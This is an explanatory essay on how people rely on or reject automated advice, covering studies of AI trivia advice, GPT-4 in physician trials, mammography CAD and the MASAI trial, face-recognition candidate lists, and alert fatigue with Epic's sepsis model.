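In operational work, the most useful thing a person without a reliable answer can do is often to say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong.

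In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% when they could consult it. The rates were 44% and 3% in a replication with stored answers, and 35% and 1% in the last experiment, which displayed the advice whether or not people asked for it. Across the groups with no money at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. In the second experiment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with the AI when no money was at stake. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers that would have been correct.

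In three of the experiments, half the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the second experiment, these participants were told about the money only at the start, and it made no reliable difference to how often they declined. In the third, the rule was repeated with every question. The third experiment's results are below, with the share of wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

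| Third experiment | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI less often (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3), declined to answer more often and got more answers right. Under the payment rule, the average person with the AI would still lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average person working alone, so both would have done better to decline all six.

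Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough (a change of criterion, in signal detection theory), though they leave the mechanism open. The confidence ratings fit another explanation equally well, in which the threshold stays the same and the AI's answer makes people feel they have passed it. The payment rule rewards answering whenever a person is more than 50% likely to be right, so it is sensible for someone who feels 76% sure to answer. If so, their mistake would be believing the AI, and reminding them that they may decline to answer would do little good.

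The design also cannot show how often ordinary use leaves people worse off. When an AI is usually right, it makes sense to decline less, and nobody has tested whether a reliable AI would reduce declining by as much. The researchers tried three newer models, which answered several of the film questions correctly but all failed on the hardest. The sums of money were small, the subject was trivia, and the researchers did not record whether anyone checked the advice elsewhere. The paper had not been peer-reviewed when IBM Think reported on it.

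### Reference tools for clinicians

Doctors have far more questions than they have time to look up. *Comparison of a Novel Machine Learning–Based Clinical Query Platform* cites a systematic review in which clinicians raised 0.4 to 0.8 questions per patient and left about two-thirds unanswered. A tool that answered more of these questions could improve care even if each answer were no better than a good textbook's.

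Two randomised trials have tested GPT-4 as an aid to physicians working through written cases. In the first, by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed the cases using their usual reference sources, and half could also consult GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports median diagnostic reasoning scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 took slightly less time per case, 519 seconds against 565, but this difference could also be due to chance.

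Access to the model did not raise physicians' scores, even though *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that the model alone scored 16 points higher on the same cases than the physicians who worked without it. Most of what the model could have contributed did not affect the decisions of the physicians who had it.

The other trial had a better result. Its 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher, with a confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.2. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, a delay that matters far more in a resuscitation room than in a clinic. The trial did not separate the benefit of the model's content from the benefit of thinking for longer. The two trials differed in their tasks and scoring, so they don't establish that language models help more with treatment than with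 diagnosis.

### What a summary leaves out

A reader can check a doubtful statement in a summary against the record, but has no statement to check when the summary leaves something out. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who worked from extracted passages were faster than people with the full text but missed more of the key information. Their own good result for passages does not resolve this concern, because their participants were looking for wrong facts, not missing ones.

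Patient records are an obvious use for machine summaries, since they are long and a doctor may have only minutes to read them. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports a trial in which eight physicians each answered 19 questions about the heart-failure history of eight patients. For some patients they had only the record, and for others they also had a machine summary and could go back to the record if the summary seemed incomplete or unreliable. They took 10.3 minutes on average with the record alone and 9.5 with the summary, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some physicians saved a good deal of time, and some cases took much less time with the summary, but a trial with only 64 reviews could easily miss a moderate average saving. The trial is close to the controlled test that Klein's field reports lack, although answering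 set questions is not the same as building up one's own picture of a patient. Reading the whole record to check for omissions also uses up the time saved, but without that check the physician has to rely on whatever the summary kept.

Doctors face the same problem when a machine drafts a document they have to sign. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 physicians wrote discharge summaries and referrals for simulated patients, either from scratch or by correcting a language model's draft. Correcting a discharge summary was on average 59 seconds faster than writing one from scratch, but the confidence interval ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower. Correcting a referral took longer than writing one.

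People also lose information when they condense it. Klein describes a study of air campaign planning in which one cell nominated targets and discussed the purpose of striking each one. The package it sent to the combat operations cell did not adequately capture those purposes, and aircraft sometimes hit targets with the wrong munitions. A language model that turned the same discussion into a list could also leave out the purposes. Prepared data can also slow a team down when nobody knows where they came from. Klein reports that teams in battle command exercises lost much of the benefit of such data because they had to find the source and check whether they could trust it.

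## Machine marks on images and face-matching lists

Unlike a summary, which can hide a fact by omitting it, a mark on an X-ray leaves the whole image visible, but it can change where a reader looks and how readily she decides that something is there. A ranked list of faces makes the reader's task harder because the software has already removed the people who would have been easy to rule out.

### Searching for something that is rarely there

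People see fine detail only in a small area around where they are looking. A radiologist reading a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) therefore moves her eyes from place to place until she decides she has seen enough. She can miss a cancer because she never looked at it, or because she looked at it and mistook it for normal tissue.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Targets can be even rarer in real screening. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, there are likely to be only three or four cancers among every 1,000 women screened in North America. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites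 studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and notes that researchers have had trouble reducing it.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, which surveys research relevant to baggage X-rays, reports that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. They find fewer of the targets but also make fewer false alarms, so they have raised their criterion for reporting a target.

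Some of this is sensible. If one bag in a thousand holds a weapon, an ambiguous shape is probably something harmless, and even an ideal decision-maker would want more evidence before calling for a search. But a missed gun does far more harm than a needless search, which is a reason to accept weaker evidence. Looking at fewer objects is harder to defend, because a screener can't weigh evidence she hasn't seen.

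### What a mark changes

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searches an image and marks anything suspicious. *The message matters* describes the usual mark in mammography as a conspicuous symbol placed over the part of the breast that may contain a cancer. A correct mark can help with both kinds of miss because it draws the reader's eyes to the spot and flags it as worth a second thought.

In one eye-tracking experiment, 42 readers watched videos of colon CT scans with and without software marks. With the marks, they looked sooner at polyps, small growths that can become cancerous. But every scan contained exactly one polyp, so the experiment provides little evidence about how marks affect readers' ability to find a second polyp that the software has missed.

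The main worry is that a reader who trusts the software may check the marks and stop before finding a second target. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* distinguishes between showing radiologists marks on chest X-rays after they finish their usual search and showing the marks from the start. Marks shown from the start may change how radiologists begin their search, how they check what they find and how much of the image they cover.

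A reader can also find more cancers with marks without getting any better at recognising them. Suppose that without marks she catches 80% of cancers and raises false alarms on 10% of healthy images. With marks, she catches 88% and raises false alarms on 18%. Her discrimination without marks is

d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12,

and with them it is

d′ = 1.17 + 0.92 = 2.09.

Her criterion falls from 0.22 to −0.13. The last two rows of the table show the effect for 10,000 mammograms that include 50 cancers.

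| | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 88% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 18% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 2.12 | 2.09 |
| Criterion, c | 0.22 | −0.13 |
| Cancers found | 40 | 44 |
| False alarms | 995 | 1,791 |

She finds four more cancers and raises 796 more false alarms, about 200 for each extra cancer. She could have had much the same result by calling women back on weaker evidence, which might still be worth doing but doesn't require a hospital to buy software.

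The overall hit rate may also rise while the reader gets worse at finding some cancers. Suppose the software marks 80% of the cancers. If the reader catches 95% of the marked ones and 60% of the others, her overall hit rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%, as in the table. She used to catch 80% of both kinds, so her hit rate for the cancers that the software misses has fallen from 80% to 60%. A trial can show this only if it reports marked and unmarked cancers separately.

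### Mammography before and after 2020

American regulators approved the first CAD system for mammography in 1998, and it became routine in the United States over the following decade. *The message matters* cites estimates that radiologists miss 20% to 40% of cancers at the first reading. But in 2007, a large study of everyday practice by Joshua Fenton and colleagues found that screening centres that adopted CAD raised more false alarms and ordered more biopsies, without a clear rise in the share of cancers they found. This result looks much like the worked example. Another large study of everyday practice, by Constance Lehman and colleagues in 2015, compared screening with and without CAD and found no improvement in accuracy.

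The newer software learns from large collections of mammograms, and the strongest test of it so far is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The trial enrolled 105,934 women in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022 and randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher.

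The radiologists could see the risk score in their worklist, but they read the image before switching on the marks. They were also told to recall every woman in roughly the top 1% of risk for further tests, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The table combines their results with the earlier ones. Sensitivity is the hit rate, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared.

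| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI therefore found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. If we treat each arrangement as a single reader, d′ rises from about 2.8 to 3.0, whereas the reader in the worked example could not improve their d′.

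The results for interval cancers are less encouraging. The trial was designed to test whether the interval cancer rate with AI-supported screening was no more than 20% higher than with standard screening, and the result met that criterion. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, but the confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers. Some of the remaining 65 may be due to chance, but the standard group probably also had many such cancers that were still undetected. Finding them early may save lives, or it may mean treating women for cancers that would never have harmed them. These cancers also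 affect the sensitivity figures, because one that stays undetected throughout the trial does not count as a miss.

The types of cancer help a little in judging whether the extra detections were useful. Of the extra 76, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. AI-supported screening found no more of the low-grade, non-invasive growths that doctors most worry about treating needlessly. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, which tends to grow slowly. Women in the AI group had fewer large or aggressive interval cancers, though Gommers and colleagues present those counts only descriptively.

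### Who reads which image

MASAI was partly a test of marks, but the program also decided how many radiologists read each mammogram and gave them a risk score before they looked, so they knew how suspicious to be. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to create a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know an image comes from a low-risk group and miss fewer cancers when they know it comes from a high-risk group.

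An example with invented numbers shows why this can work. The same reader examines the same 10,000 mammograms with 50 cancers, but the program first puts 700 of them, including 40 of the cancers, in a high-risk pile. In that pile she accepts weaker evidence, catching 88% of cancers and raising false alarms on 18% of healthy images. In the other pile she requires stronger evidence, catching 70% of cancers and raising false alarms on 5.5% of healthy images. She finds about 42 cancers and raises about 630 false alarms in total, compared with 40 cancers and 995 false alarms when she used one criterion for every image.

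Her d′ within each pile is still about 2.1, so she is no better at recognising a cancer than before. Her results improve because she changes her criterion according to information from the program. In the earlier example, by contrast, the marks made her more willing to recall women in general. Sorting the images into piles also reduces the problem of rare targets, because about one image in 18 in the high-risk pile contains a cancer.

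MASAI cannot show how much each part contributed, because the groups differed in the number of readers, the risk scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the highest-risk women. The radiologists also knew which group they were reading for, and they may have learned as they went. Among the first 80,000 women, detection was only 20% higher with AI, and the researchers suggest that the radiologists later became used to the program and trusted it more.

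The radiologists did not accept everything the program flagged. It gave 7.2% of the women its highest score, but the radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the AI group. Even in the group they were instructed to recall, they recalled just 38.9%. Those rejections kept false alarms down, though the published figures do not show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

Other ways of organising the work have had different results. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study of 11,998 women in which two radiologists both used AI. On ordinary mammograms, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%, but the radiologists did no fewer readings. The comparison group came from earlier years, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. In two other studies, in Sweden and Hungary, AI with a single radiologist found 4% to 5% more cancers than two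 radiologists without AI.

One of these, ScreenTrustCAD, also tested a way of using AI that doesn't affect the radiologists' own search. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the program's result, while the program acted as a third reader. If its score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than ordinary double reading. It can't distract the radiologists during their first search, but it doesn't reduce their work.

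All of MASAI's results come from one country, one AI product and one make of X-ray machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening. A clinic with less experienced radiologists could get different results from the same software.

This arrangement is harder to copy at an airport, because a screener has a queue and a moving belt, while a radiologist can read an image hours after the patient has gone home. Smugglers might also learn which shapes the software overlooks, a problem that doesn't arise with tumours. Software that works well on ordinary bags could do worse once people start packing to get past it, and a screener who has stopped searching beyond the marks would do the most harm then.

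### A list of people who look alike

Face recognition software can check whether two photographs show the same person, or it can search a database to identify an unknown person. In a search, the software turns the face in the photograph into numbers and compares them with the numbers for every face in the database. It gives each comparison a similarity score and shows the user the highest-scoring faces, in order. Software that always shows the top eight will show eight faces even if the right person isn't in the database.

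The wrong people on a face-matching list look much more like the suspect than random strangers do, because the software selects the most similar faces in the database. Suppose that one person in 10,000 looks enough like the suspect to be confused with them. A database of 20,000 people would contain about two such people, while a database of a million would contain about 100, from which the software would pick the most similar. A larger database may therefore be more likely to include the right person, but it also produces more convincing wrong candidates. Better software can add to this problem because it is better at finding similar faces.

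*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists of this kind, which Australian passport staff use to look for applicants who already hold a passport under another name. For each real application photograph, the type of software used by the passport office picked the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Thirty-six students looked at 300 lists each and either picked a match or said there was none.

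The students were right on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. Half the lists had no match in them, which the students didn't know, so answering "no match" every time would have scored 50% but missed every fraud. Ageing also made the task harder, since the two photographs of an adult were taken almost ten years apart on average.

White and colleagues gave the test to 24 passport officers who checked the software's lists as one of their duties and had worked at the passport office for an average of eight years. The officers did no better than people without training. Seven specialist examiners, who spent much of their time comparing faces in detail, scored 20 percentage points higher. Kahneman and Klein's second condition for skilled intuition may help explain the officers' result. An officer who overlooks a fraudulent application will probably never hear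 about it, so years on the job give little practice with feedback.

Natural ability also matters. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, scored 76% on a candidate-list test, compared with 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. The gap between the super-recognisers and the examiners could easily be due to chance.

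In a benchmark test, software of the type used in the passport study put the right person in the top eight about 90% of the time. White and colleagues concluded that human error could make the whole system half as accurate as such benchmarks suggest. Their figure doesn't apply directly to a passport office, where true matches are very rare. Staff there will probably say "no match" more readily than the students did, so they would make fewer false accusations and miss more frauds. Software has improved a good deal since 2015, and the best now rivals trained examiners. Better software leaves the right person off the list less often, but the person checking the list still has to choose between lookalikes.

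The case of Robert Williams shows how this can go wrong in a criminal investigation. In 2018 a man stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through face recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. Detroit detectives then showed a security contractor a line-up of six photographs, including his. She had seen the video but not the theft, and she picked Williams. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

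The line-up added little to the evidence from the software match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and a witness who had seen the man only in the video then picked Williams for the same reason. A line-up fairly tests a witness's memory when police have a reason other than resemblance to suspect the person in it, but someone they found by searching for lookalikes is likely to stand out even if he is innocent.

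### A verdict beside two faces

Software can also give a verdict on whether two faces belong to the same person. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured how such a verdict affects the person who has to confirm it. They gave 376 volunteers a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or another person. For each pair, half of those shown labels saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels were right only half the time.

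| | No label | "Same person" | "Different people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-person pairs judged the same | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| Different-person pairs judged the same | 19% | 25% | 17% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| Criterion, c | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The labels shifted people's decision criterion, so that they needed less resemblance to call two faces the same when the pair was labelled "same" and more when it was labelled "different". Discrimination (d′) was slightly lower with a "same" label, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Earlier researchers had suspected that labels drew attention away from the faces, but Howard and colleagues argue that d′ should have dropped if that were so.

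The effect was modest, with ratings differing by 0.39 of a point on average between the two labels, although in the middle of the scale this was enough to turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain". The effect was the same size whether people were told the label came from a computer or a human, even though 18% said they distrusted other humans to identify someone and only 8% said they distrusted computers to do so. People's stated trust in a source may therefore be a poor guide to how much it sways them.

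A verdict can also help people. These labels carried no information, so following them could not help anyone, but with an accurate algorithm the same shift would move people towards the right answer most of the time. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which a fictitious algorithm was right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on 20%. Correct labels raised people's accuracy and wrong ones lowered it, even when the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. In a later experiment, people did better with verdicts from real software than without them.

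The human is usually there to catch the software's mistakes, but when the software is wrong, its verdict pushes the human towards the wrong answer. The verdict has more influence when the faces are harder to judge. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, by Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), found this effect with masked faces. Time pressure has a similar effect, as the title of the face-matching study above indicates, and people who check identities at work often deal with both difficult faces and time pressure.

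Howard and colleagues suggest that an examiner with enough time should judge the faces without knowing the algorithm's result, so that a third party can combine the two judgements. They cite 2018 research by Jonathon Phillips and colleagues, which found that combining such judgements improved accuracy. Combining helps because one judge's correct answer can outweigh the other's mistake. An examiner who sees the algorithm's result first is more likely to repeat its mistakes, so her judgement adds less. Even separate judgements may share some mistakes, since humans and algorithms both tend to confuse people of the same sex, age and race.

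A border officer has only seconds for each traveller, and impostors are rare, like weapons in bags. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* finds that software can help people notice these mismatches. But when the software rejects a genuine traveller, there is often an innocent explanation, such as an old or badly lit photograph. Howard and colleagues expect that officers who keep finding such explanations may get into the habit of overruling the software when it reports a mismatch.

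## False alarms and the rejection of correct advice

A border officer who habitually overrules face recognition software may be making a mistake, or may have noticed that nearly all its warnings are false. Some arithmetic helps to tell the two apart.

Suppose an alarm monitors 10,000 cases, of which 100 (1%) contain a target. It goes off for 90% of the targets and 5% of the other cases, producing 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. The person who answers the alarms therefore finds nothing wrong about 85% of the time, even though the engineer who tested the system can truthfully report that it catches 90% of targets and stays silent in 95% of harmless cases.

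### Where to set the threshold

Most alarms of this kind calculate a score and go off when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold corresponds to a person lowering their criterion. The table shows the same alarm at three thresholds, with discrimination (d′) fixed at 2.93.

| Threshold | Targets caught | Targets missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 73 | 27 | 99 | 42% |
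| Middle | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Low | 97 | 3 | 1,485 | 6% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 17 more targets and adds 396 false alarms, about 23 for each extra target. Lowering it from middle to low adds about 141 false alarms for each extra target. Someone who thinks a missed target is as bad as 50 false alarms should therefore choose the middle threshold. If they think it is as bad as 200, they should choose the low one, and if they think it is only as bad as 10, the high one.

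Designers and operators can easily disagree about that figure. A company that sells fire alarms may be sued over a fire that its product missed, but the operator is the one who gets up at night to check false alarms, and her other work suffers. If she has a good chance of noticing a fire herself, a missed warning also matters less to her than the designer assumes.

### How people respond to alarms

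In a laboratory experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted people doing a demanding computer task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* reports that about 90% of participants answered roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true, while the rest tended to answer all of them or none. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty and colleagues, 1995) reports that people also took longer to respond when a smaller share of the warnings was true.

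Some people start ignoring alerts altogether. Karin Molander, an emergency physician, told Scientific American that colleagues were turning off alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, without acknowledging them, because so many were false.

Whether any of this is a mistake depends on what else the person knows. Suppose checking an alarm takes five minutes and 15% of alarms are true. Finding a target then takes about 33 minutes of checking on average. The operator should answer every alarm if a target is worth that much time, and none otherwise. Matching, which here means answering 15% of alarms at random, would find only about 14 of the 90 targets that the alarm caught, so it is a poor strategy when all the alarms look alike.

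A nurse may ignore an alarm because she can see that the patient has just rolled over onto a sensor. If she ignores 85% of alarms and none of those needed a response, she has done nothing wrong. We can't tell from a low response rate whether staff are careless unless we also know which alarms they ignored.

In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens and colleagues (2009) looked for this kind of carelessness among American air traffic controllers. Nearly half of the alerts about aircraft on converging paths were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no less likely to respond to alerts. Controllers can see the aircraft on radar, so they can judge an alert for themselves.

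An operator who knows that an alarm sometimes fails to go off will spend more time watching the raw readings and less on her other tasks. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had people track a target on a screen while an automated aid watched a set of gauges for faults. Missed warnings mainly made people less willing to trust the aid when it was silent. False alarms did that too, but also made people less ready to act when the aid gave a warning, so they did more damage overall. However, a missed warning in a hospital may lead to a death, which a laboratory score for tracking and gauge-reading does not reflect.

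### Sepsis alerts

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids can save lives, but the first signs look like those of many other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured discrimination by the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

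The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes part of the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted on it, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, which is less useful than predicting the sepsis they will miss.

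The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. It correctly flagged the other 843, which made up about 12% of its alerts. Its d′ was only about 0.5. Eight quick examinations to find one case of a deadly illness may be worthwhile, but doctors had already given most of those 843 patients timely antibiotics. Only 183 of the flagged stays, about one in 38, were sepsis cases in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

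*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the timing more closely, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The researchers counted the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis) as a sign that a clinician had recognised the problem. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. The researchers scored the model three times, removing more of its later predictions each time.

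| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so before treatment began, the alerts were right about as often as alerts on randomly chosen patients would have been. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, and much of its apparent accuracy seems to have come from data that doctors created by acting on their own suspicions of sepsis.

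The last row may slightly understate the model's performance, because doctors also order lactate tests for patients they don't suspect of having sepsis, and a model has less data early in a stay. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals that worked differently had published evidence of benefits to patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. It still performed well when the researchers counted only predictions made before the doctors' first orders. In the cases it detected, the typical warning came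 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the health system. Despite the improvement, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version as of August 2025.

Most alerts were still false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. This share depends heavily on how common sepsis is. The model wrongly flagged 4% of the patients without sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet the alerts in Oregon were right more often, 26% of the time against 20%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 to 37 across the health systems, so a hospital that uses another hospital's threshold may give its staff too many alerts or miss many patients.

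Those percentages count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues estimated that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. They recommend temporarily silencing repeat alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to test this approach before adopting it.

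Their preprint covers 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, where the model ran without showing its scores to staff. They found six false alerts for each true one when they counted each patient once. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the ratio rose to 24 to one and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. It fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one. A false alarm soon after admission could silence a correct alert later. These hospitals had not tuned the model to their patients, so a tuned version might do better.

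Even a warning that comes before the formal start of sepsis can be too late to help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. Epic's new model typically issued an alert only about two hours before that point in one of the four health systems, and about ten hours before it in another. Sepsis is easier to recognize in a written case than on a busy ward, so the survey probably overstates how early clinicians act in practice.

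### What happens after the alert

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that staff at five hospitals entered an evaluation for 89% of the 31,591 alerts from Johns Hopkins University's Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Unlike the people in the laboratory, they responded far more often than the alerts proved correct. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's model in 2023.

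Clinicians' feedback had led the TREWS team to hold back each alert until there was some sign that an organ was failing. This reduces false alarms but gives less warning. The AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports that in a field study published in 2022, patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than other patients with alerts. They were also less likely to die. But the study did not randomly assign patients to a quick or slow response. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians may still have confirmed alerts faster in the clearest cases or on well-staffed shifts.

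*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes the design of SCREEN, a randomized trial of sepsis alerts in Saudi Arabia. The alerts were hidden in all 45 wards at first, and every two months the researchers switched them on in five more, in random order. The alert used a simple score based on blood pressure, breathing rate and alertness, and both a nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that, among 60,055 patients, fewer died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were on.

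Epic's second model predicts sepsis better than the simple score used in the SCREEN trial, according to Wong and colleagues. So a less accurate alert can still save lives if staff have to act on it. However, the trial ran from late 2019 to mid-2021, and the patients with visible alerts mostly came later than those without, which makes the effect of the alerts harder to separate from that of the pandemic. False alarms can also harm patients directly, because, as *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* notes, more screening may mean more antibiotics and more resistant infections.

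An alert can also add less when staff already work quickly. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two randomised trials in emergency departments. In one, with 598 patients, a sepsis flag combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In the other, at a Thai hospital where patients already got antibiotics in a median of 50 minutes, an alert cut the wait by four minutes. Another review, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, includes an evaluation that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

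### Seeing a machine make mistakes

Doctors had good reason to ignore many of the alerts from Epic's first model. But people also reject advice from machines they know to be more accurate than the alternative, a tendency called algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes experiments in which people either predicted how well business students would do from their application data or ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts. Some participants first saw how the model's forecasts turned out, while others saw the results of human forecasts, of both or of neither. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's.

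People who had seen a model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it outperform a human forecaster. Seeing human mistakes put them off human judgement much less. Participants tended to think a person could learn from mistakes and improve with practice, but doubted that the model could.

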